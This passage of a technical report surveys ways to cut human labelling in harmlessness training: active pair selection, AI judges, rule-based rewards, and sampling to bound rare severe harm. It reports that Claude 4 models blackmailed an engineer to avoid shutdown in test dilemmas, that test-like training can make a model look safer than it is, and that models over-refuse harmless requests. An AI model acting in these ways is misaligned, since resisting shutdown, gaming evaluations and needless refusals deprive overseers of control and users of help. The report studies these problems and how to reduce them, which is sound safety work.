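When there are many features, a developer can look for the ones that comparisons have hardly tested so far. Suppose 90 comparisons have tested one feature and 10 have tested another, all equally informative. D-optimal design, a standard statistical method, maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which here is the product of the two counts. Another comparison on the first feature would raise the product from 900 to 910, while one on the second would raise it to 990, so a developer using this method would choose the second.

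G-optimal design instead reduces the largest uncertainty in the predicted score difference for any pair in the pool. In Zhu and colleagues' example of four responses, all but one of the comparisons tested the same feature, and the policy chose a bad response. Either method would help there by quickly selecting more comparisons that test the neglected feature.

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that these methods can still waste judgments if the goal is to order every pair correctly. Suppose the estimated score difference is 4 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. G-optimal design would choose the first pair because its range is wider, even though the whole range is above zero, so the order is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimate from the margin of error and picks the pair with the highest result. Here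 it picks the second pair, which gets 0.3, while the first gets −2.

The greedy rule provably needs fewer judgments than G-optimal design in a case with d separate features and one pair for each. One pair has a small score difference ε, and all the others have a difference of 1. G-optimal design spreads its judgments almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 judgments against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

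Zhao and Jun also give a more general bound for a second algorithm. Its main term depends on the actual score differences in the pool instead of the worst case:

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of max over pairs of (uncertainty² / score difference²)

The minimum is over all ways of dividing the judgments among the pairs. No method that works on every such problem can do much better than this term. If no true score difference exceeds 5, the term is at most about 19 times the corresponding lower bound.

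The full bound is much less useful for setting a budget, because the algorithm starts with a warm-up phase whose length grows with d². For 4,096 features, the warm-up alone takes more than 20 billion judgments, even ignoring a logarithmic factor. The algorithm also collects a second set of labels for every pair from its main phase. It can't use the first set in its error formula, which assumes that earlier answers did not influence the choice of pairs.

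The greedy rule needs no warm-up. Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training only the final scoring layer of a reward model and choosing 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on its pairs predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while choosing the closest pairs did poorly early but then improved quickly. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses, the greedy rule again did best on average, but some of the confidence intervals for its lead included zero. Zhao and Jun did not report separate results for harmlessness.

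### Disagreement within an ensemble

Large neural networks don't provide a simple margin of error for their predictions. One substitute is an ensemble, a group of reward models that start training from different random values. If the models make different predictions about a pair of responses, the existing data probably aren't enough to determine which one people would prefer.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe two ways to use this. One picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. The other picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the members' own predictions. Suppose response A is in fact safer than response B:

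| Chance that people pick A | Average prediction | Variance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member predicts 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half predict 95%, half predict 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |
| Every member predicts 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 bits |

The average prediction is 50% in both of the first two rows, but only the second pair is worth paying a person to compare, because the members disagree about it. In the first row, they all predict a tie. In the third, they are all wrong, and a human comparison could correct them, but neither rule would select the pair because they agree.

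Training many large models takes a lot of compute. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty in a few combinations of the network's parameters, and use it to sample as many models as they need. In simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat four others in the number of comparisons needed, and it ran faster. They did not test it on language models.

### Skipping pairs the model can already predict

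A developer can also consider pairs of responses as they arrive and pay for a human judgment only when the outcome is uncertain. Ji, He and Gu (2024) analyse one such method, APPO, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, assuming that each response's score is a weighted sum of d features. Under APPO, the developer buys a judgment only if earlier comparisons have left enough uncertainty about the features on which the two responses differ.

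Up to logarithms and some other factors, its total regret and number of judgments are at most

regret: d²/Δ  judgments: d²/Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest score gap between a best response and any worse one, across all prompts. The algorithm can safely skip a pair only if its uncertainty about that pair is below about Δ/√d. At most about d/Γ² comparisons can have an uncertainty above a threshold Γ, so setting Γ to Δ/√d gives the bound of about d²/Δ² judgments.

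With Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 250,000 judgments for 50 features and 1.7 billion for 4,096 features. Neither number grows with the number of prompts, so the algorithm eventually stops needing human judgments. However, it requires the value of Δ in advance, and one prompt with two almost equally good responses can make Δ tiny.

The practical version, ADPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons. It asks for a label when the predicted score difference is below a threshold, and otherwise trains on its own prediction. (The published formula has this inequality the wrong way round, but the paper's explanation and results fit the rule as described here.) The researchers tested it on about 62,000 labelled pairs:

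| Threshold | Asks for a label if the predicted majority is below | Labels used | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 58.1 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 58.6 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 59.0 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 58.8 |
| No skipping | – | 62,000 | 58.7 |

About half the labels were enough to match the full dataset on average across six benchmarks, which covered reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. The improvement at a threshold of 1.5 came from the truthfulness test. The average on the other five was slightly lower than with all the labels.

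### DeepMind's test with 200,000 prompts

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They tried four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | After collecting all the comparisons |
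| Periodic | Latest policy | Random | Retraining after every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Current policy | Two of 16 responses, at random | After every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The two of 16 responses with the most ensemble disagreement | After every 64 comparisons |

The ensemble's 100 members shared the main body of the reward model to save computation. They differed only in small networks at the end, which added less than 5% to the model's parameter count. For each prompt, the algorithm calculated every member's prediction for all 120 possible pairs and chose the pair whose predictions varied most across members.

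In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A similar rule for harmlessness might skip a pair of differently worded refusals and select a refusal and a partial answer.

Models trained with earlier online methods tended to improve and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal.

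Each trained model's score was how often its responses would beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. Choosing better pairs accounted for only part of this tenfold reduction, because online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training.

The paper also projects that one million comparisons with exploration would match one billion offline, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation from the fitted curve

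w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate after n comparisons, a is the number at which the curve reaches 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The paper does not give the values of a and b. If 20,000 comparisons match 200,000 and one million match one billion, then b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training.

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, and the projection extends the exploration curve to five times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. The tenfold saving was measured, but the 1,000-fold saving depends on the curves keeping their shape far beyond the experiment's range.

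A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated people's choices between responses using the Bradley-Terry formula. The prompts covered general uses such as writing, coding and science. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Anthropic could have replaced its 44,000 harm comparisons with 4,400.

Real annotators would also slow the process. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, or most of a year at one round a day. Larger batches would be faster but might save fewer judgments.

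### Targeted labels for harmful content

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google tried active learning on unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a large pool of ads. Clustering then finds similar ads with different labels, and experts label these themselves. The developers retrain the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process.

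In tests with a model of 3.25 billion parameters, 250–450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowdworker labels, and agreement with experts rose by 55–65%. The number of labels fell by a factor of roughly 220 to 400, while the 10,000-fold reduction in the title is the maximum reported. Because the tests changed both the labelers and the selection method, they don't show how much selection contributed. They also used absolute labels to train a classifier, which is easier than training a policy to respond safely.

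Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested targeted labelling on comparisons, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. They keep the labels with the strongest agreement, reverse those with the strongest disagreement, and send people some of the doubtful pairs next to the reversed ones.
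4. They train a new reward model, giving the human labels extra weight and leaving out many of the remaining doubtful pairs, and repeat the process.

With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. The improvement per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged policies trained on the resulting data better than the starting model in 58.1% of contests, compared with 55.7% for policies trained on all the human labels.

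Choosing the right pairs was not enough on its own. In a separate test, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% when the researchers neither gave human labels extra weight nor left out doubtful pairs. Accuracy reached 87.7% when they did both. Labelling in rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over labelling everything at once, but very small batches brought no clear benefit, so Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds.

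These accuracies are much higher than the roughly 72% that Bai and colleagues' formula gives for Anthropic's helpfulness data. The test labels may therefore have been cleaner or easier to predict than ordinary human judgments, and the 6% figure may not apply to newly collected comparisons. The main results also don't separate harmlessness from helpfulness.

### Harms that selection can miss

All these methods rely on the model's own estimate of what it has yet to learn. If every reward model in an ensemble gives the same high score to bomb-making instructions worded as a safety warning, the variance is zero and nobody sees the pair. Models that share most of their network and all their training data are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

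Some methods then reinforce the error. ADPO trains the model on its own confident predictions, and RLTHF reverses labels without human review when the reward model strongly disagrees with them. In RLTHF, people do check a sample of the pairs that look easiest, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. If one pair in 10,000 involves a particular harm, the sample has about a 1% chance of including such a pair.

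Developers also can't select a dangerous response if the policy never writes it. Generating 16 responses per prompt instead of two gives such a response more chances to appear, without requiring more human judgments. Suppose 1% of 200,000 prompts are dangerous requests and the policy gives the disguised instructions once in a million responses to them. The instructions then have a 3% chance of appearing at least once with 16 responses per prompt, compared with 0.4% with two.

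Selection also gives annotators harder pairs. Suppose annotators split 95–5 on half of the pool and 60–40 on the other half. In a random sample, 22.5% of single judgments would go against the majority. If the algorithm chose only the close pairs, 40% would. Close pairs may also take longer to judge, so a tenfold reduction in comparisons might not reduce the cost tenfold.

Lin and colleagues got better results by removing pairs with similar scores, which seems to contradict rules that seek them out. The explanation may be that more data can settle some of these pairs but not others. A model can predict a small difference because it lacks data or because people are divided. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can help separate these cases, whereas a threshold on the predicted difference treats them the same. For harmlessness, the order of two equally safe responses matters little.

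### Checking what selection leaves out

The simplest safeguard is to spend part of the budget on randomly chosen pairs. Adding 2,000 random comparisons to 20,000 selected ones would reduce a tenfold saving to about ninefold. The developer can then compare the model's most confident predictions on the random pairs with people's choices. If the model gave one response at least a 95% chance of winning in each of 1,000 pairs, people should choose the other response no more than about 50 times. If they choose it 100 times, the model is overconfident and the selection rule is probably skipping pairs the developer should buy. Checking each type of harm separately makes good results on common harms less likely to hide bad results on others.

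Random sampling finds few examples of uncommon harms, so a developer may want to sample risky-looking responses more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to do this on a content platform. Items with higher risk scores are more likely to be selected, but every item has some chance, and items with a lower chance get more weight in the final estimate.

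Suppose a model marks 10,000 of a million responses as risky. The developer samples one in 10 of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, and people find 300 harmful responses in the first sample and two in the second. Scaling up each sample gives an estimate of 3,000 harmful responses among those marked risky and 2,000 among the rest, so the model would have missed about 40% of the harmful responses. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, but it would justify taking a larger sample of the unmarked responses.

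A developer can also test the selection rule on a known harm. The developer would remove all examples of, say, poisoning from the training data, put some poisoning pairs into the unlabelled pool, and see how often the rule picks them. If the rule picks them no more often than chance, it would probably do no better at finding a harm nobody has thought of.

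## Replacing human comparisons with written rules and AI judges

Choosing better pairs reduces the number of comparisons people have to make. A developer can reduce it further by writing rules for what counts as harmful and having a language model make the comparisons. People still provide a few labels for tuning the AI judge and check the result.

### Comparisons from sixteen principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to be less harmful without using any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One asked which response a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. The method has two stages:

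1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. It then criticizes its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, and repeats this until there are four revisions. The researchers train another model on the revised answers.
2. The new model writes two responses to each prompt. An AI judge reads the pair along with a random principle, and the probabilities it gives to the two options become the label. These comparisons train a reward model, and the rest is ordinary RLHF.

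The second stage produced 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness, more than four times the 44,000 that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. The researchers trained the reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

Using the judge's probabilities as labels worked much better than recording only the winner. But when the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the trained models gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, 60% corresponds to a score difference of 0.4, so no single AI judgment could push two scores far apart.

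Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human comparisons about harm. However, the test favoured the new method, because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained objection to an evasive answer if both were equally harmless. The crowdworkers who supplied the older training data had often rewarded evasive refusals. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions, which human annotators could have followed too.

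Too much training also made some models scold users or tell almost everyone who sent a hostile prompt that they were valued and cared for. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help and required no new human labels.

### Rules that an AI grader can check

A principle that asks for the less harmful response leaves the AI judge to decide what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave the judge much less discretion. Working at OpenAI, they broke a detailed policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology, criticizes the user or provides any of the requested content. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the policy's reward during training is

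total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where the features φ come from the grader's probabilities and the weights w determine how much each one counts. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should refuse, decline gently or comply. The researchers fitted the weights on AI-written responses whose correct order followed from the rules. For a dangerous request, for example, a plain refusal ranks above a refusal with a lecture, which ranks above the instructions. With so few weights to fit, about 300 prompts per category were enough.

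The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. For comparison, they also trained a model on human annotators' safety ratings of roughly 27,000 responses, four to each of about 6,700 prompts. The table gives the results for their largest models. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

| Training data | Harmful content, human evaluation | Harmless requests refused, human evaluation | Harmful content on unsafe WildChat prompts, AI grader |
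|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Training on the rules prevented most of the needless refusals but let through more harm than training on human ratings did. On the WildChat prompts, the rule-trained model produced harmful content about 20 times as often as the model trained on human ratings, according to the researchers' own grader, and about four times as often according to two other automated classifiers. Mu and colleagues combined harmful content and needless refusals into one score, on which the rule-trained model got 97.1 and the model trained on human ratings got 91.7. That score treats the two failures as about equally bad, which a developer worried about severe harm would not accept.

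The human ratings caused so many refusals partly because they gave the reward model too few examples of a refusal being wrong. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a badly rated response, and a model trained on this first version of the data refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers added badly rated refusals by hand and trained again. Another 27,000 ratings with the same imbalance would probably not have solved the problem.

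They also tried cutting the human data to 518 responses. A medium-sized model trained on these refused 28.5% of harmless requests, compared with 24.7% when trained on the full human data and 6.3% when trained with the rules. (The published table appears to have two column headings swapped, so these figures follow the paper's text.) Different people labelled the two sets of 518, so this is only a rough comparison of rules with ratings.

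### Teaching the model to reason about the rules

Rule-based rewards give the policy to the grader but not to the model being trained. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught the model the policy. They first had a model write out its reasoning and an answer with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and an AI judge that also had the policy selected the good examples. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that it would learn to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, again using an AI judge.

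People still write the policies, but they don't have to write model answers or label them. Guan and colleagues reported that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, and reduced needless refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe behaviour that remains in such models to the base model they started from.

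### Giving reasons instead of more examples

Anthropic ran into a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which in tests with fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats where the model had no tools to act with. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. More comparisons of chats without tools would not have covered this situation.

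The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas like those in the test.

| Added training data | Amount | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
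| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the roughly 10,000 examples behind the second row removed only a third of the bad behaviour, even though the AI behaved well in every example. Choosing the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary RLHF worked even worse. Examples in which the AI explained its values were far more effective, with about the same amount of text.

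In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only suggests what to do, so the training is very different from the test. An AI model wrote these conversations in several steps. In the most important step, it reread each answer alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. On a separate, broader set of automated audits, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test result without reducing misalignment in the audits, so it can make a model look safer than it is. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than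 Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The constitution had 16 principles in 2022. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, now describe it as a 20,000-word document that Anthropic uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

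It is less clear how far this kind of training generalizes beyond the audits. The main test covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, and most of the experiments used Anthropic's smaller models. After training on the documents, models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

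### From detailed rules to broad values

OpenAI has also put more weight on general values. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the company's public description of intended model behavior around five values. The most basic is being faithful to what people intend. The others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, helping people make their own choices, and taking care over the work and the people it affects. The change is meant to help models use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The update also drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

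Broad values may apply to more situations, but grading responses against them is harder. A model can easily check whether a refusal contains an apology, but checking whether a response took account of an action's foreseeable consequences requires judgment. People may need to label more examples to find out whether the AI judge grades such responses the way they want.

There is little evidence yet on how well the new values carry over to models' behaviour. Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* that OpenAI's current models do not fully reflect the update and that the company is exploring new ways to train them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Human comparisons that nearly everyone answers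 the same way have the same weakness.

### The human judgments that remain

In these methods, most of the remaining human judgments of harm were for testing. For *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers made 8,135 harmlessness comparisons to test 24 versions of the models and none for training. People also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses to tune their grader, then evaluated about 1,060 responses from three finished models. They also sorted 1,338 test prompts by the kind of response each one called for.

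The developer also has to find out whether the AI judge is biased. Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs, each with a refusal and a careful answer to a borderline medical question. The AI judge picks the refusal as less harmful in 70% of them. People then judge a random 2,000 of these pairs and disagree with the AI on 300:

- In 270 pairs, the AI picked the refusal and the person picked the answer.
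- In 30 pairs, the AI picked the answer and the person picked the refusal.

The AI therefore picked the refusal 240 times too often, which is 12% of the sample. Subtracting these 12 percentage points from the AI's 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

| Data | Estimated share preferring the refusal | 95% margin for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 AI comparisons | 70% | ±0.3 points |
| 2,000 human comparisons | 58% | ±2.2 points |
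| Both, with the correction | 58% | ±1.6 points |

It would take about 3,600 human comparisons to reach a margin of ±1.6 points without the AI, so the AI labels save about 1,600. When the AI has labelled far more pairs than people have, the number of human comparisons needed is about

n = (disagreement rate − bias²) / (standard error)²

In the example, the disagreement rate is 0.15, the bias is 0.12 and the standard error is 0.0082. The saving depends mainly on how often people and the AI agree. Mu and colleagues found 85–96% agreement between human and automatic labels on whether a prompt called for compliance, a firm refusal or a gentle refusal. If agreement in the example were 95% and the bias 0.04, the 2,000 human comparisons, combined with the AI's labels, would give an estimate as precise as about 10,000 human comparisons alone.

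Harmlessness comparisons are noisier than that. If two annotators agree on 66.5% of pairs, as in Dai and colleagues' data, and all pairs are equally hard, an AI that always matched the majority would still agree with a single annotator only about 79% of the time. The 2,000 comparisons would then be worth only about 2,300. The AI labels would be more useful if annotators knew the guidelines well and agreed more often.

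An overall correction can also hide biases in opposite directions, such as too many refusals on medical questions and too few on cybercrime. Measuring the bias to within 1.6 points in each of PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 harm categories would take 38,000 human comparisons, nearly as many as Anthropic's original 44,000. Measuring it to within 5 points would take about 4,000.

A developer who finds a bias can rewrite the judge's instructions and have it relabel the 100,000 pairs, which Mu and colleagues point out is much faster than collecting human data again. But the new instructions may fit the 2,000 checked pairs better than they fit other pairs, so the next check should use new pairs.

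### Why more AI labels can't remove a shared error

The total error of an average has two parts:

(typical error)² = bias² + variance / number of labels

Only the second part shrinks as labels are added. In the example, increasing the AI comparisons from 100,000 to a million would reduce the sampling margin from 0.3 points to 0.1, but the estimate would still be 12 points too high. A reward model trained on the million labels would learn the preference for refusals more precisely.

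Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Constitutional AI*, drawing on all 16 principles made the reward model more robust, probably because a badly worded principle affected only some of the labels. But if the judge doesn't recognize a recipe for a rare poison, it will miss the recipe whichever principle it is given, and a different model trained on similar text may miss it too.

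Human checks reveal this kind of error only if they include the relevant pairs, and a random sample will probably miss a rare harm.

People can also share errors. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments on self-harm requests, some annotators preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. An AI judge corrected to match those annotators would have made the same mistake.

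### How well AI models judge

AI models can judge clear cases of harm fairly well. In 2022, Anthropic's models picked the better response in well over 90% of 221 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers had to write 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms, to keep the test useful.

Mu and colleagues found that larger graders were much more accurate. Their smallest grader judged about 44% of the yes-or-no statements correctly, and their largest about 94%. Asking about one simple statement at a time also worked better than asking for an overall rating under a long policy. When they trained models with weaker graders, the models stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests. A developer who measured only harmful responses would not have noticed the grader was poor.

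Results on ordinary preference data are less impressive. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a reward model trained only on GPT-4o's labels misjudged about a quarter of the test pairs from Anthropic's data.

A model may be good at demanding tasks but still judge poorly when the answer can't be checked. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The scores measure judgment of research, so they are not error rates for AI judges of harm. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic tasks.

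With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Almost all of them scored within two standard deviations of chance. The human figure also depends on the method, and agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the models had too little opportunity to reason or search the web.

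The project also got more consistent human judgments by having researchers score the proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68% among judgments that researchers marked as strongly confident. By the single-pair formula, that difference would cut the number of judgments needed per pair from 100 to 17. Part of the gain comes from leaving out the cases people were unsure about, and discussion takes time. But this procedure could give developers a smaller and more reliable set of human labels for checking an AI judge of harm.

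## Checking that severe harm is rare

After training, a developer may want to show that the model causes severe harm in fewer than one response in a million. This requires drawing prompts at random from real use, having the finished model answer them, and asking people whether each response is severely harmful. More comparisons can't replace these absolute labels, because they only rank responses. A harmlessness limit imposed in training can't replace them either, because it restricts only average harmfulness.

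Even very rare harms matter when a model is used at scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a harm that occurs once in a million responses would occur 2,500 times a day.

### The rule of three

Suppose the model gives a severely harmful response with probability p. The chance that n independent tests contain none is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives

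e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If none of n tested responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At any higher rate, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one harmful response. A limit of one in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 responses, all labeled harmless, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

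A model that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is one in two million, there is only a 22% chance that none of three million responses will be harmful. At one in 10 million, the chance is 74%.

The developer can allow for a few failures by planning a larger test:

| Harmful responses found | 95% upper limit | Responses needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3.0 million |
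| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 17.0 million |

The developer has to choose the size of the test in advance, because extending it after each failure gives a bad model extra chances to pass. A developer who retrains the model to remove a failure also has to start the test again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested.

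*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) does a similar calculation for new kinds of misbehaviour. The OpenAI researchers used AI graders to audit about 700,000 sampled responses from real use of GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a sample of that size would rule out rates above about one in 230,000. Their threshold was higher, about one in 35,000, because they assumed that the audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Rates for known kinds of disallowed content ranged from 3.7 in 100,000 responses for self-harm to 110 in 100,000 for sexual content.

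### A filter and the harm it misses

People can check for severe harm without reading every response. Suppose a developer has 10 million responses to real prompts and wants to show that at most 100 of them, or 10 in a million, are severely harmful. An automatic filter flags the 10,000 most suspicious responses. People read all of those, plus a random 30,000 of the rest.

| | Responses | Human labels | Harmful responses found | 95% upper limit on harmful responses |
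|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 9,990,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 999 |

The total could be as high as 1,039, ten times the target. Responses the filter did not flag account for 96% of that upper limit, so checking the flagged responses more carefully would hardly lower it.

Suppose the filter in fact misses 20% of severe harm. Ten harmful responses then remain among the 9.99 million unflagged ones, and a random sample of 30,000 has a 97% chance of containing none of them. To bring the limit for the unflagged responses down to 60, people would have to read about 500,000 of them and find no severe harm. Including the flagged responses, that takes 510,000 labels, compared with about 1.2 million without a filter for the same chance of passing, roughly 61%. The filter cuts the labeling by more than half, but nearly all the remaining labels are for unflagged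 responses.

Another option, which takes very few extra labels, is to measure the filter's miss rate on known examples of harm. If it catches 80 out of 100, the 40 cases found imply about 50 in total, with a 95% range of roughly 45 to 56. This estimate assumes that harm in real use is as easy to detect as the known examples. If the filter catches only 10% of the harm in real use, the total is 400 rather than 50.

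A developer can sort responses into several bands by the filter's score, rather than using a single cut-off, and have people label a random sample from each band. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for comments on online platforms. A poor filter makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the estimate relies on people's labels in every band.

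*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes a content platform that has sampled items every day for over a year, giving more weight to risky ones. A language model labels the items, and the platform checks those labels against a trusted reference set. This reduces the need for human labels, but any bias in the model's labels needs the same kind of correction as bias in an AI judge's comparisons.

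### Testing risky prompts more often

The developer can also choose which prompts to test. Suppose 1% of users' prompts concern dangerous subjects, but half of the test prompts do. Such prompts are then 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so a harmful response to one of them counts as 1/50 of a case in the estimate, while a harmful response to an ordinary prompt counts as about two cases.

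If only the dangerous 1% of prompts could lead to severe harm, 30,000 clean tests on them would be enough to show an overall rate below one in a million, because they would show a rate below one in 10,000 on those prompts. But 30,000 clean tests on ordinary prompts, the other 99%, would also show only a rate below one in 10,000. The hundredfold saving therefore depends on having another reason to believe that ordinary prompts are safe.

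### Making rare responses more common

A prompt that usually gets a safe response can still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% got a harmful response at least once.

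Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples by making an unsafe version of each model, mainly by shifting its internal activations away from refusal. They sampled responses from this version and multiplied each harmful one by

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

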